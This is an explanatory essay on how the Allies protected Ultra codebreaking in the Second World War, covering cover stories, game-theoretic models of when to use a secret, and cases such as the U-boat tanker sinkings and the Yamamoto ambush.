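Three of the sample disguises are shown here in slightly shortened form.

| What the listeners learned | What the commander wants to pass on | What he should write |
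|---|---|---|
| An enemy unit has postponed its attack by two hours | Expect an attack at a certain hour | Reconnaissance shows a considerable enemy concentration. Prepare for an attack within the next three hours, or before nightfall |
| The enemy on a hill will withdraw at dusk | Stop him from withdrawing | Keep close contact with the enemy on the hill. If he shows signs of withdrawing, attack him |
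| Two armoured divisions appear to be working together on one flank | Expect more tanks than we thought | Photographs show more tanks than estimated, probably nearer 70 than 50 |

In the first example, the troops lose the exact hour but still have time to get ready. The warning is also vague enough to have come from a pilot who had seen vehicles gathering. The order about the hill needs no false source, because a commander might tell his men to keep close to the enemy on any day. In the last example, the staff replace a deduction from radio messages with an invented rough tank count, which a photo interpreter might well have produced. The risk is that the photographs may not exist, which is presumably why the staff who later named five divisions in place of one insisted that any photographs or prisoners they cited be genuine.

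Eisenhower's staff also banned the phrase "reliable source". Officers had been using it in reports to avoid mentioning interception, but the Germans had evidently learned what it meant. Because staffs used the phrase regularly for intercepted information, a German officer could pick out those items in a captured report and compare them with his own side's radio messages to see which codes were unsafe. From then on, Allied Force Headquarters wanted such reports not to mention the source at all, even vaguely. Officers using a radio telephone had to write out what they were going to say beforehand and stick to it.

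### What the disguises cost

Early in the war the British disguised Ultra as reports from secret agents, and invented a master spy called Boniface who supposedly ran a network in Germany. Brigadier John Tiltman, a senior British codebreaker, later told the Americans how officials had reacted. Those who knew the real source used the reports properly. Others guessed the source and sometimes used the reports carelessly, but Bletchley had no control over these people because officially they did not know the source. A third group believed the cover story and threw the reports away as the work of "untrustworthy scoundrels".

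The last reaction was understandable, since spies are often unreliable and some make things up. The story meant to deceive the Germans had also deceived the people who needed the information. In the calculation at the start, the Boniface story reduced *p*, the risk of losing the source, but also *g*, the gain from using it. According to USCIB, the British had dropped this disguise by the end of 1943, apparently for political reasons and not because it had failed as cover.

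Secrecy caused similar trouble with the French First Army in 1944 and 1945, which fought under an American army group but could not be told about Ultra. The Americans estimated that the Germans opposite it had about a quarter of its strength, while the French insisted that the Germans outnumbered them four to one. The Americans could not show the French their best evidence, and the French protested indignantly for about six months before they began to trust the estimates.

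Cover could also mean bombing places the Allies would otherwise have left alone. In March 1945 a decrypt showed that two factories were making all the ammunition for medium howitzers on the German western front. American bombers destroyed them within hours, and hit at least two similar targets nearby to make the choice of targets look less well informed. Those extra attacks put the aircrews, and anyone working at the sites, at risk to protect the secret.

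USCIB nevertheless concluded that the rules in force late in the war were sound and workable, protected the source, and allowed "maximum operational usage". The intelligence services were judging themselves, largely from reports by officers whose job had been to apply the rules. The Germans trusted Enigma until the end of the war, which is good evidence that the secret survived. Showing that the Allies got as much out of Ultra as they could have is much harder. It would require a record of the attacks that commanders gave up, or never proposed, because they could not arrange cover.

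The NSA report expresses less confidence that everyone obeyed. The Ultra officers found it hardest to stop generals from using decrypts without cover, a temptation that was at times "well-nigh irresistible". Nobody could check every order and conversation, and daily reminders did not always work. One officer put up a poster that reduced the regulations to five simple rules.

Some officers who received only disguised information thought they were missing a good deal. The general commanding XXIV Corps in the Pacific and his intelligence officer wanted to read all the Ultra themselves. Their Ultra officer warned in his final report that corps headquarters would oppose any policy that made them rely on the vaguer wording of orders.

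## When to use a secret: two mathematical models

The wartime rules barred commanders from risking Ultra for a momentary advantage but did not define how large an advantage would justify the risk. Two mathematical models from the Cold War address that question. In the first, the holder of a secret waits for an important enough occasion to use it, and chance determines whether the enemy then discovers it. In the second, the enemy watches every move and draws the right conclusion from it, so the holder has to decide how much to let the enemy learn.

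### Waiting for high stakes

Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, saw that broken codes, spies, double agents and new weapons all raise the same problem, because using any of them for a surprise may give it away. His paper *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979) uses a dice game to illustrate the choice between acting now and waiting. His figures fit a game in which each roll costs $3.50, and the player may stop after any roll and collect $3 for each point on the die. A player who stops after the first roll makes $7 on average. Waiting for a six loses him $3 on average, because he usually pays for many rolls. He does best by stopping at the first roll of three or more, which makes him $8.25 on average.

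The player can use only one roll, whereas codebreakers can often use a broken cipher again. In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) adapted the model to secret ways into an opponent's computers, which may also work more than once. Their version has seven quantities.

- The stakes, *s*, are what the holder would gain by using the secret in the present period. He knows today's stakes and how often high and low stakes occur, but not when the next high ones will come.
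- The threshold, *T*, is the lowest stakes at which he uses the secret.
- *G*(*T*) is the average of the stakes on the occasions when he does use it.
- Stealth, *S*, and persistence, *P*, are, as before, the chances that the secret survives a period of use and a period of disuse.
- The discount, *w*, is what a gain of 1 in the next period is worth today. It is a little below 1, and in a war it can stand for the chance that the fighting will still be going on.
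- *V* is the value of having the secret at all.

In any period the stakes either reach the threshold or fall short of it. If they reach it, the holder collects the stakes and has a chance *S* of still having the secret, worth *V*, in the next period. If they fall short, he collects nothing and has the better chance *P* of keeping it. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × [*G*(*T*) + *wSV*] + [1 − Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)] × *wPV*

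Since *V* is on both sides, we can collect the terms and solve for it:

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *G*(*T*) ÷ [1 − *wP* + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *w*(*P* − *S*)]

The best threshold is the one that makes *V* largest. There is also a simpler way to find it. Using the secret today is worth *s* + *wSV*, and leaving it alone is worth *wPV*. The two are equal when

*s* = *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*

The holder should act if the stakes exceed this break-even level and otherwise wait. This is the calculation from the start of the report with a discount added, because *P* − *S* is the extra risk of losing the secret by using it. The right-hand side doesn't depend on today's stakes, so one threshold works for every occasion.

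### An example with a die

Suppose a fair die sets the stakes in each period, and *w* and *P* are both 0.99, so the secret is very likely to last if nobody uses it. The table shows the secret's value under each threshold, for three levels of stealth.

| Use the secret on | *S* = 0.9 | *S* = 0.5 | *S* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any roll | 32.1 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| 2 or more | 35.4 | 7.9 | 4.4 |
| 3 or more | 37.8 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
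| 4 or more | 38.8 | 9.5 | 5.4 |
| 5 or more | 37.0 | 10.1 | 5.8 |
| 6 only | 28.8 | 9.9 | 6.0 |

This example uses a stealth of 0.9 and a threshold of 4. The die shows 4 or more half the time, and the average of 4, 5 and 6 is 5, so the top of the fraction is 0.5 × 5, or 2.5. The bottom is 0.0199 + 0.5 × 0.0891, or about 0.064, which gives a value of about 38.8. The break-even stakes are 0.0891 × 38.8, or about 3.5, so a 4 is worth the risk but a 3 is not.

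With a stealth of 0.5, the break-even stakes rise to 4.9, so the holder should wait for a 5 or a 6. At 0.1, they rise to 5.3, so he should act only on a 6.

In this model, cover is anything that raises stealth. Suppose that attacking a convoy without cover leaves a one-in-ten chance of keeping the secret, and that sending a reconnaissance flight first raises the chance to nine in ten. With the flight, the codebreakers' side can act on half of all occasions instead of one in six. On average it will use the secret about nine times before losing it, instead of about once, and the secret is worth more than six times as much. Even if cover halved the gain from every attack, the secret would still be worth 19.4, more than three times its value without cover.

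### Secrets that will not last, and stakes that are very unequal

Persistence also makes a secret more valuable, but it has the opposite effect on when to use it, because the holder of a more persistent secret should wait for higher stakes. In Axelrod and Iliev's example, the discount is 0.9 and each use halves the chance that the secret survives. If persistence is only 0.1, the holder should use the secret at any stakes, since he will probably lose it anyway. If persistence is 0.8, he should wait until the stakes reach 3, and if it is 1.0, until they reach 4.

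The British had to be careful with their ability to find each day's Enigma settings, because that ability lasted for years. Any one day's settings expired at midnight, so there was no point in saving them.

Persistence also depends on the time between important events. Axelrod pointed out that if a secret is equally likely to be lost in any year, it is more likely to be lost between one important event and the next in peacetime, when such events are rare. A government that expects a long peace therefore has more reason to use its secret on something smaller, such as influencing what weapons its rival buys.

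If the stakes never vary, the holder of a secret gains nothing by waiting. A criminal with stolen credit card numbers gains about as much from using them today as next month, so he should start at once and continue for as long as they work. In international affairs, by contrast, the most important events matter far more than typical ones. Axelrod and Iliev represented this by changing the payoffs on the die to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With the same discount and persistence as in the table, and a stealth of 0.9, the holder should wait for one of the top two numbers instead of the top three. With a stealth of 0.5, he should wait for the 32.

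The stakes also depend on whether the secret is relevant. In Axelrod's example, a resource that involves tank operations is of little use in a crisis that mainly involves aircraft, however serious the crisis.

Axelrod and Iliev applied the model to a Chinese decision they thought was a mistake. In September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with a Japanese patrol ship near disputed islands, and Japan detained the captain. China then abruptly stopped exporting rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars. It had accounted for 97 per cent of the world's exports. Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China to avoid being vulnerable to the same threat again. In the model's terms, China had a resource with high persistence and very low stealth, and used it when the stakes were only moderate.

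Axelrod and Iliev may have been right, but they were outsiders estimating how much the Chinese government valued the captain's release. They also treated the power to coerce as permanently lost, although customers can return to the cheapest supplier. The model has no term for recovering a lost resource, which Bletchley did when it broke the U-boat key again.

An opponent who follows the threshold rule will leave his best secrets unused while the stakes are low, so a long quiet period is poor evidence that one's ciphers or computers are safe. Axelrod concluded that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large.

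### An enemy who learns from what you do

In Axelrod's model the enemy discovers the secret with a fixed probability, without any reasoning. The second model deals with what he can work out. The mathematicians Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns developed it between 1965 and 1968, while studying arms control negotiations for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Their five reports came out as a book decades later (Aumann and Maschler, 1995), and the work contributed to Aumann's Nobel prize in 2005. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) includes among the model's applications a conflict in which one side may be able to understand the other's communications.

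Two players play the same game over and over. At the start, chance picks one of two payoff tables, A or B, with equal probability, and only one player knows which. In each round the informed player chooses a row and his opponent chooses a column. The number where they meet is what the informed player gains and his opponent loses. Both see each other's choices afterwards, but the uninformed player does not see the payoffs. The informed player wants the highest average gain over a very long series of rounds.

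The first pair of tables represents a hypothetical case in which Germany has two ciphers and Britain has broken one. Germany knows that one is broken but not which. Each week Germany sends its important orders in the first cipher (Left) or the second (Right). Britain sends its aircraft after targets from the first cipher's traffic (Top) or the second's (Bottom). Britain gains 1 if Germany uses the broken cipher that week and Britain acts on it, and 0 otherwise. The first cipher is the broken one in table A, and the second is in table B.

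| | A: Left | A: Right | B: Left | B: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If Britain acts on the broken cipher every week, it gains 1/2 on average in the first week, because Germany can only guess which cipher to use. Germany then sees which cipher the British acted on and switches to the other, so Britain gains nothing from then on.

Britain does better by tossing a coin each week to decide which cipher to act on. Half its flights are wasted on traffic it cannot read, but Germany learns nothing from them, and Britain gains an average of 1/4 a week for as long as the game lasts. This is the most it can gain in the long run, and a player who did not know which table was the true one would gain the same amount. *Game Theoretic Aspects of Gradual Disarmament* (Aumann 2025, a reprint of the original report) describes this as a case in which a player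 cannot benefit from his information in the long run.

If both sides know when the game will end, Britain can toss the coin until the last week and then act on the broken cipher, because it will not need the secret afterwards. Over five weeks this brings an average of 0.3, compared with 0.1 for acting on the broken cipher from the start.

### The value of not using what you know

To find the best plan for other tables, we need to know how much the informed player can gain by ignoring what he knows. Let *p* now be the probability that the uninformed player assigns to A being the true table. If the informed player ignores his information, the two are in effect playing with an average of the tables, with weight *p* on A and 1 − *p* on B. Let *u*(*p*) be the most he can be sure of gaining per round in this average game.

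In the average of the two cipher tables, the payoff is *p* for Top and Left, 1 − *p* for Bottom and Right, and 0 otherwise. If the informed player chooses Top with probability 1 − *p*, his expected payoff is *p*(1 − *p*) whichever column his opponent picks, and no other mixture guarantees him more. So *u*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*). This is 1/4 when the opponent thinks the tables are equally likely, and it falls to 0 as the opponent becomes sure of either one.

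Replacing each 1 in the tables with −1 gives a game that could describe a navy with two harbours, one of them bombproof, and an enemy who does not know which. The navy chooses which harbour to keep its ships in (Top or Bottom), and the enemy chooses which to bomb (Left or Right). The navy loses 1 only if its ships are in the vulnerable harbour when the enemy bombs it.

The navy should use its information fully from the first day by keeping all its ships in the bombproof harbour. The enemy soon works out which harbour that is but can do nothing about it, so the value of the game is 0. If the navy ignored what it knew and tossed a coin, it would lose 1/4 a round, since *u*(*p*) is now −*p*(1 − *p*).

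### Revealing part of the secret

In the third pair the uninformed player has three columns to choose from.

| | A: Left | A: Middle | A: Right | B: Left | B: Middle | B: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The informed player gains nothing by revealing which table is in play. If the uninformed player learns that it is A, he can play Middle forever and lose nothing, and if he learns that it is B, he can do the same with Left. Hiding the table doesn't help the informed player either, because an uninformed player who thinks the two tables equally likely can play Right. He will sometimes lose 2 and sometimes gain 2, but on average he loses nothing.

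The informed player can still gain 1 per round by giving a partly reliable hint. Before the first round, he picks a row at random, choosing Top with probability 3/4 if the table is A and 1/4 if it is B. He then plays that row in every round.

When the uninformed player sees Top, he should put the probability of table A at 3/4, even if he knows exactly how his opponent made the draw. He then loses an average of 3 a round by playing Left. He loses 1 by playing Middle, because the table may still be B, and 1 by playing Right, because he loses 2 three times as often as he gains 2. If he sees Bottom, he should put the probability of A at 1/4, and the losses for Left and Middle are swapped. Either way he loses at least 1 a round on average, because the hint makes Right a bad choice but leaves him too uncertain to find a safe alternative.

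The informed player cannot push his opponent's belief in whichever direction he likes. The belief rises to 3/4 half the time and falls to 1/4 half the time, so its average is still 1/2. In a quarter of games the hint points to the wrong table. Hints have to be right more often than wrong to move the opponent's belief as intended, because an opponent who knew they were always false would believe the opposite.

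The table below compares the three plans for each pair, starting from equal probabilities.

| Payoffs | Long-run gain from hiding everything | From revealing everything | From the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ciphers | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4, by hiding |
| Two harbours | −1/4 | 0 | 0, by revealing |
| Three columns | 0 | 0 | 1, by revealing part |

Aumann and Maschler proved a theorem that gives the long-run value of all such games. If you graph *u*(*p*) for *p* from 0 to 1 and stretch a string tightly over the top of the curve, the string traces the smallest concave function above *u*. The value of the game is the string's height at the opponent's starting belief. For the two ciphers, the curve is already an arch, so the string lies on it and there is nothing to gain by revealing. For the two harbours, the curve sags between two ends at height 0, and the string runs straight across. For the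 third pair, the curve is shaped like an M, with peaks of height 1 at *p* = 1/4 and *p* = 3/4 and a dip to 0 between them, which the string crosses at height 1.

The informed player can reach the string by making a random draw, as in the third game, that moves his opponent's belief to points where the string touches the curve, and then ignoring his information. He can't get above the string because there is a limit to how much his opponent's belief can move over the whole game. The belief has to stay between 0 and 1, and on average it moves neither up nor down. Since it moves whenever his choices depend on the truth, they must eventually hardly depend on it. From then on, he gains about *u* at whatever belief his opponent has reached.

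Renault gives a limit on how much a shorter game can add to the average payoff. With two equally likely tables, the limit is the largest payoff in the tables, ignoring signs, divided by the square root of the number of rounds. Over a hundred weeks of the cipher game, Britain could therefore average at most 0.35 instead of 0.25.

All this assumes that the true table stays fixed. In that case, the informed player never needs to reveal anything after the first round, as *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) explains. If the table can change during play, his opponent's knowledge goes out of date, and the informed player may have to decide repeatedly whether to reveal more.

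### How people play these games

Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, had volunteers play three such games. In one, the informed player should hide his information, in another he should use it fully, and in the third he should reveal part of it. The games lasted from one to five rounds, and the volunteers played each version twenty times.

Having the information never made people worse off on average, and it was worth less in longer games, as the theory predicts. Players used their information very accurately when it was worth using, but could not ignore it completely when they should have hidden it. The economist Nick Feltovich had earlier run two-round versions of the hiding game and found that informed players used their information too much and earned surprisingly little. The published version of the later experiment, Jacquemet and Koessler (2013),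 is more cautious than the first report. It says the value of the information did not always match the theory, although the general pattern did.

These participants played only a few rounds for a little money, so the results are weak evidence about how generals behave. But the participants' mistake was much like that of the commanders who acted on decrypts without cover.

### What the models leave out

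Judging by the cipher game, a secret like Ultra should have been worth almost nothing in the long run, yet the British benefited from it for years. The main reason is that the model's uninformed player reasons far better than the Germans did. He knows that one of his ciphers is broken, sees everything his opponent does and understands the opponent's plan. The Germans trusted Enigma and blamed radar when something looked odd. In another respect, the model gives the holder of the secret too much of an advantage, because the losing side does not see the payoffs, whereas a real navy notices when its ships sink.

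Axelrod's model can describe an enemy who reasons badly by giving stealth, *S*, a high value. But it assumes that *S* is the same for the tenth use as for the first. If *S* is 0.9, the chance of keeping the secret through ten uses is about 35 per cent, whether they come in one week or over several years. Real suspicion builds up gradually, so one lucky sighting means little to the enemy, but ten in a month may lead him to hold an inquiry. If so, the holder should consider how often he has used the secret lately as well as the current stakes, and should sometimes stop using it for a while.

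The first model also assumes that today's stakes don't help the holder predict tomorrow's. Suppose a 4 always came the day before a 6, a 3 always came before a long run of 1s, and he could use the secret only once. He should then act on the 3 but wait on the 4, so no single threshold would be right both times. Axelrod acknowledged that a threshold is not always best in more general models. Codebreakers face this problem in practice, because a message about fuel supplies may be the first sign of an offensive in which the cipher would be worth much more.

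Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, also object that the stakes are too vaguely defined to be useful, since every situation looks high-stakes in tense political times. They add that the model leaves out the harm that follows discovery, such as the damage to relations between Germany and the United States over the alleged tapping of Angela Merkel's phone. Axelrod and Iliev had said that the gain from using the resource should account for such losses, so this objection is partly about how Axelrod and Iliev wrote the formula.

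Paulson and Griffin's own model adds up gains and losses date by date. If these stay constant or shrink steadily, they find the attacker should act immediately or never. Waiting would not bring a better opportunity. They also ran simulations in which the gain moved up and down at random over ten periods. With small movements, the best time to act was usually the last period, and with large ones it was usually soon after the start. But they picked the best moment in each run after seeing the whole run. An attacker can't do that, so these results don't give him a rule to follow.

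An enemy who suspects that someone is reading his messages can also set a trap by sending a false one and watching for a reaction. The threshold rule makes this easier, because he knows to invent a target too valuable for anyone reading his messages to ignore. The usual cover, a reconnaissance flight, does not help much. If an aircraft turns up over an empty patch of sea where he has invented a convoy, the flight itself is evidence of a leak. Neither model allows for this, since in both the holder's information is always true.

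In their basic form, both models also have only one opponent, whereas Ultra was used on several fronts. *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-sum Games* (2021) gives an example in which a player should reveal part of his information in one game and hide it in another. If the second opponent learns what the player reveals in the first game, that opponent's belief also moves to 1/4 or 3/4, and the player can guarantee a payoff of only 3/16 in the second game instead of 1/4.

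The analysis is more complicated when both sides have secrets, as they usually do. Axelrod and Iliev left this case for later work. Renault describes a repeated game of this kind in which the highest payoff one player can guarantee himself is −1/4, while the lowest his opponent can be sure of holding him to is 0. Because these figures differ, the game has no single value when it has no fixed end.

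Nobody can measure most of these numbers. In 1943 George Marshall could not tell whether he had lost a source, let alone what the chances of losing it had been. But a bad estimate may do less harm than one would expect. In the die example with stakes from 1 to 6, if stealth is really 0.1 and the holder thinks it is 0.9, he will act on a 4 when he should wait for a 6. His secret will be worth 5.4 instead of 6.0, a loss of about 9 per cent. Too much caution does more harm in this example. If stealth is really 0.9 and he thinks it is 0.1, he will wait for a 6 when he should act on a 4, and will lose about 26 per cent.

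With stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the result is reversed. A holder who wrongly thinks his secret is robust now loses about 20 per cent of its value, while one who wrongly thinks it is fragile loses only about 5 per cent. If a few occasions in a war matter far more than all the others, a staff that cannot estimate the risk should assume the secret is fragile.

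## Attacks that could have exposed the codebreakers: U-boat tankers and Admiral Yamamoto, 1943

In 1943 American forces used decrypts to make attacks that were hard to explain any other way. In April, fighters shot down the plane carrying Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the commander of the Japanese fleet, after US Navy codebreakers had read his flight timetable. From June, American aircraft carriers hunted the submarines that refuelled other U-boats, often close to their secret meeting points in the mid-Atlantic. The Allies lost neither source as a result, although the Germans investigated the security of their ciphers several times.

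### The tankers

Most U-boats were too small to carry enough fuel for long operations off America or in the South Atlantic, so Germany built submarine tankers, which began work in the spring of 1942. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, reports that the tankers had refuelled other boats 390 times by May 1943, and that two refuellings could extend a cruise to as much as 81 days.

Germany never had many U-boat tankers. *Growth, Significance and Decline of the U-boat Refueling Fleet*, a chapter of an American naval history, counts twelve that had entered service by the start of June 1943, three of which the Germans had already lost. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who directed the U-boats, took great care to protect the rest. The tankers met other boats far from the convoy routes and beyond the range of land-based aircraft. Every boat kept radio silence as it approached. Messages about a meeting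 disguised the meeting's position, or had an extra layer of encipherment that only officers could remove, or both.

In the winter and spring of 1943 the codebreakers knew the time and place of many of these meetings well in advance, yet there is no clear case of the Allies attacking one because of a decrypt. According to the naval history, the main reason was a shortage of ships, and fear of exposing the codebreaking was "probably secondary". The few carriers in the Atlantic were escorting convoys or looking for German merchant ships trying to run the blockade.

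By June the convoys were safer, and over the summer and autumn five small escort carriers hunted U-boats. Decrypts now arrived less regularly than in the spring, but this mattered less because Dönitz usually announced a meeting days, and sometimes two weeks, ahead.

In *Ultra and the Campaign Against the U-boats in World War II*, Russell (1980) traced what decrypts contributed to three of the sinkings. On 12 June, aircraft from the carrier *Bogue* sank the tanker U-118. A few days earlier they had badly damaged another U-boat, and Dönitz had sent two tankers to help it. The boats had trouble finding one another and used their radios, so Allied listening stations could take bearings on them. The Americans did not read these messages until the day after the sinking.

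On 13 July, aircraft from the *Core* caught U-487 on the surface while its crew were hauling a floating bale of cotton aboard. The Americans did not know its exact position, but they knew from decrypts that it was heading for a favourite refuelling area near the Azores. In August they learned from a decrypt where U-117 was to wait. Dönitz then sent a message moving the meeting by about twenty miles. The Americans took eight days to break it, but by then an aircraft from the *Card* had already found the tanker.

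Sinking one tanker could disrupt the plans of many other boats. U-487 was supposed to refuel a group of eleven boats on their way to the Far East. By the end of August the Allies had sunk five of the eleven, and a sixth had turned back.

From June to December 1943 the Allies sank ten tankers. Germany added three and ended the year with two. Carriers sank only five of the ten, all at or near meeting points. Land-based aircraft sank four and warships one, all during intensified patrols against U-boats travelling to or from port. Writers have often credited Ultra with all ten sinkings, but the historian Clay Blair, in a passage quoted by *WWII Myths* (2012), called this a myth. Relying on a secret American study, the Operations Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the Role of Decryption Intelligence in the Operational Phase* (1952), he wrote that decrypts had helped to sink only two of the nine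 tankers lost that summer. Russell's account implies three. The difference may be U-118, since radio bearings did much to bring the *Bogue* to it.

If Blair is right, the Allies gained less from using decrypts against the tankers than people used to think, and exposed the source less often.

### "Too true to be good"

Kenneth Knowles ran the US Navy's U-boat tracking room in Washington, and Rodger Winn ran the Admiralty's in London. Knowles had learned the work from Winn and, according to HistoryNet, saw how sparingly Winn and his superiors used Ultra. The two men worked closely together, but the Americans were willing to take more risks.

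Knowles described one of these risks many years later, in a talk printed in Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles (1977), *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic*. A tanker was due to meet several U-boats in a remote part of the western South Atlantic. The Americans had little cover for an attack, only a doubtful aircraft sighting and a partial radio fix that might have matched it. They attacked anyway and, as Knowles remembered it, sank the tanker and two of the other boats. Winn signalled him, "Too true to be good". The commander of a surviving U-boat questioned the security of German communications, but his superiors trusted the cipher and did nothing.

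Knowles admitted that the Americans had gone "out on a limb", but he thought the attack was worth it because it broke up a group of U-boats in the area where the Allies were then losing the most ships. He also believed that time was short, because Germany was developing much faster submarines and a transmitter that could send a whole message in about ten seconds. The transmitter would have defeated the direction finders and might have made messages much harder to intercept. Under the threshold rule, a source that may soon be lost is worth using for smaller gains.

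The British had more to lose if an attack on a tanker exposed the codebreaking, as Knowles acknowledged, because their country depended on the convoys that the Admiralty was using decrypts to steer around the U-boats. Jürgen Rohwer, a German naval historian who spoke at the same session, reported that U-boats found 4 per cent of the convoys on the North Atlantic route from June to August 1941, when Bletchley was reading U-boat messages quickly. They found 34 per cent in the second half of 1942, when the Allies had no decrypts and there were only slightly more U-boats on the route.

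### Radio bearings as cover

When the US Navy told a carrier where to search, it usually presented a position from a decrypt as an estimate from direction finding. A listening station can measure the direction a radio signal is coming from, and the sender should be near the point where bearings from several stations cross. The Allies had thirty or more such stations around the Atlantic, from Iceland to South Africa and Brazil. Knowles received a rough position within half an hour of a U-boat's transmission, and a better one, based on eight to twelve bearings, within an hour. Even so, only 15 to 20 per cent of the positions were accurate to within fifty miles.

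The disguise worked so well that, according to USCIB, the wider US Navy believed direction finding had won the campaign. The Americans acted on the decrypts more boldly than the British but told fewer people about them. Only three people on the staff in Washington handled the decrypts, and perhaps six senior officers knew they existed, while in London many more of the people working on naval intelligence knew.

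This cover had a weakness, because direction finding works only if someone transmits. The boats were supposed to keep silent near a tanker, so a suspicious German could have asked how bearings had led a carrier to them. But the boats did not always keep silent, as the sinking of U-118 shows, and until early June 1943 the tankers routinely sent beacon signals to guide other boats in. Dönitz then told his captains not to ask for a beacon until they had searched for two days without success. In October he ordered the boats to stay submerged on the day of a meeting, surface shortly before sunset and refuel mainly at night. These precautions made sense against aircraft and direction finders, but they did little against an enemy who could read the messages giving the meeting place. Carrier aircraft sank two more tankers at meeting points that month.

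### What the Germans investigated

In 1941 the British used decrypts to sink or capture seven tankers and supply ships that had gone out to support the *Bismarck*. The losses led to the first serious German inquiry. According to Russell, the German naval staff looked for a breach of security and put the losses down to spies and chance.

Another German review, described by the Naval Submarine League, considered a British order of 17 September that the Germans had decrypted. The order sent ships to either side of St Paul Rocks, near the equator, as if the British knew where the U-boats were patrolling. The reviewers thought that ordinary sightings, air reconnaissance and Britain's excellent direction finding could explain the order. This was reasonable, since the British did learn a great deal in all these ways, but a single incident can nearly always be explained like this.

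The inquiry that Hinsley recalled also had some reason for blaming radar. U-boats carried receivers that warned them of Allied radar, but the Allies switched to a much shorter wavelength that the receivers could not pick up, and aircraft began to appear without warning. NSA's *Battle of the Atlantic Volume 3 Technical Intelligence From Allied Communications Intelligence* describes a "radiation specter", the German fear that the receivers were giving off radiation that aircraft could follow. The Germans built receivers that did not radiate, and only later discovered the new radar. They were right that the Allies had a secret device. A decrypt might bring a carrier to the right part of the ocean, but its aircraft then often found the U-boat by radar, and the crew had no chance of noticing anything but the radar.

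The worst scare came in March 1944. *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher*, from the same American naval history, lists a minor alarm in August 1943 and a warning from captured U-boat men that September. In February and March 1944, the Germans lost the *Charlotte Schliemann* and the *Brake*, two surface tankers that were refuelling U-boats in the Indian Ocean. This time they reviewed U-boat meetings going back to September 1943, instead of only the latest loss, and changed their cipher arrangements at once.

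British warships had sunk both tankers. Although the British were generally more cautious, their attacks on supply ships led to two of the most serious German investigations, the 1941 inquiry and the one that followed these sinkings.

The changes of March 1944 did not stop the codebreakers, because the Germans had been guarding mainly against the capture of their key lists and other documents. New keys make a stolen list useless, but Bletchley was used to finding new keys every day. The Germans knew that an enemy might work out keys from the messages themselves, but thought this would take too long to be useful.

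### What the German changes cost the Allies

The Germans nevertheless made several changes, for various reasons. The table is based mainly on Beesly and colleagues.

| Date | Change | Cost to the Allies |
|---|---|---|
| November 1941 | A code to disguise map squares in messages | After each new version, positions were uncertain for minutes or, often, days |
| Early 1942 | A separate key, Triton, for the Atlantic U-boats | About ten months without their messages |
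| March 1943 | A further change to the U-boat cipher | About ten days' blackout, during a very bad month for convoys |
| March 1944 | Emergency changes after the loss of the *Brake* | No lasting loss |
| Second half of 1944 | More keys for officers only, or for a single boat | Messages that the codebreakers could not break, at least not in time |

The disguised map squares caused trouble for the tracking rooms for two and a half years. A decrypt might show exactly when a tanker would be refuelling, but its position was in a code that the rooms had to solve from bearings, sightings and past patterns. According to the U-boat Archive's *Admiralty*, they had to guess in this way until the US Navy captured U-505, with the code on board, in June 1944.

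Historians disagree about why the Germans introduced Triton, the change that harmed the Allies by far the most. Russell suspected that some of the naval staff had not believed the reassuring result of the 1941 inquiry. Rohwer attributed Triton to the growth in U-boat radio traffic, which had risen from 192 messages a day in 1939 to 473 in 1941 and was still increasing. Enciphering too many messages with the same settings is dangerous. He did attribute the disguised squares to fear that someone had compromised the cipher. If he was right about Triton, the Allies suffered their worst loss because the Germans followed routine good practice, and hiding the codebreaking better would not have prevented it.

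Rohwer also dated the fourth Enigma wheel to March 1943, whereas Hinsley dated it to the start of the 1942 blackout. Either way, the March change was frightening. In the first twenty days of the month, U-boats sank 40 of the 202 ships in four eastbound convoys. Bletchley overcame the change sooner than it had feared, partly because the Germans used the old and new systems side by side.

Patrick Beesly, Winn's deputy, was amazed that Dönitz did not make more radical changes earlier. The officer-only and single-boat keys show what Dönitz could have done, but they would have been troublesome in 1943, when he was directing large groups of U-boats by radio and every boat needed to read his orders.

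### The ambush of Admiral Yamamoto

Yamamoto planned a tour of Japanese bases in the Solomon Islands in April 1943 to raise morale after the defeat at Guadalcanal. His staff sent the timetable by radio. The Allies intercepted it on 13 April, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2023), or on 14 April, according to the National WWII Museum. Major Red Lasswell, a Marine officer at the Navy's codebreaking unit in Pearl Harbor, decrypted the message.

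The message contained almost everything an attacker could want to know. On the morning of 18 April, Yamamoto would leave Rabaul in a medium bomber, escorted by six fighters, and land at eight o'clock at Balalae, a small island near Bougainville. The message also described his boat trip to the next island and his return that afternoon. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes the Japanese commander at Shortland, one of the stops, who was furious that anyone had sent such a detailed message so close to the front.

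Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, had to decide whether to use it, and he discussed the decision with his intelligence officer, Edwin Layton. Yamamoto had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor and would be hard to replace, and the Americans might never get another chance. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the danger was that Japan would quickly realise the Americans were reading JN-25, its main naval code. Reading that code had given them their warning before Midway, and they expected to need it for the rest of the war.

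Nimitz decided to attack. Station HYPO's *Admiral Yamomoto Shoot Down Memo from Adm Wenger* (2026) says that President Roosevelt may have told the Navy Secretary to "get Yamamoto", but the South Pacific WWII Museum says that no document shows anyone above Nimitz made the decision.

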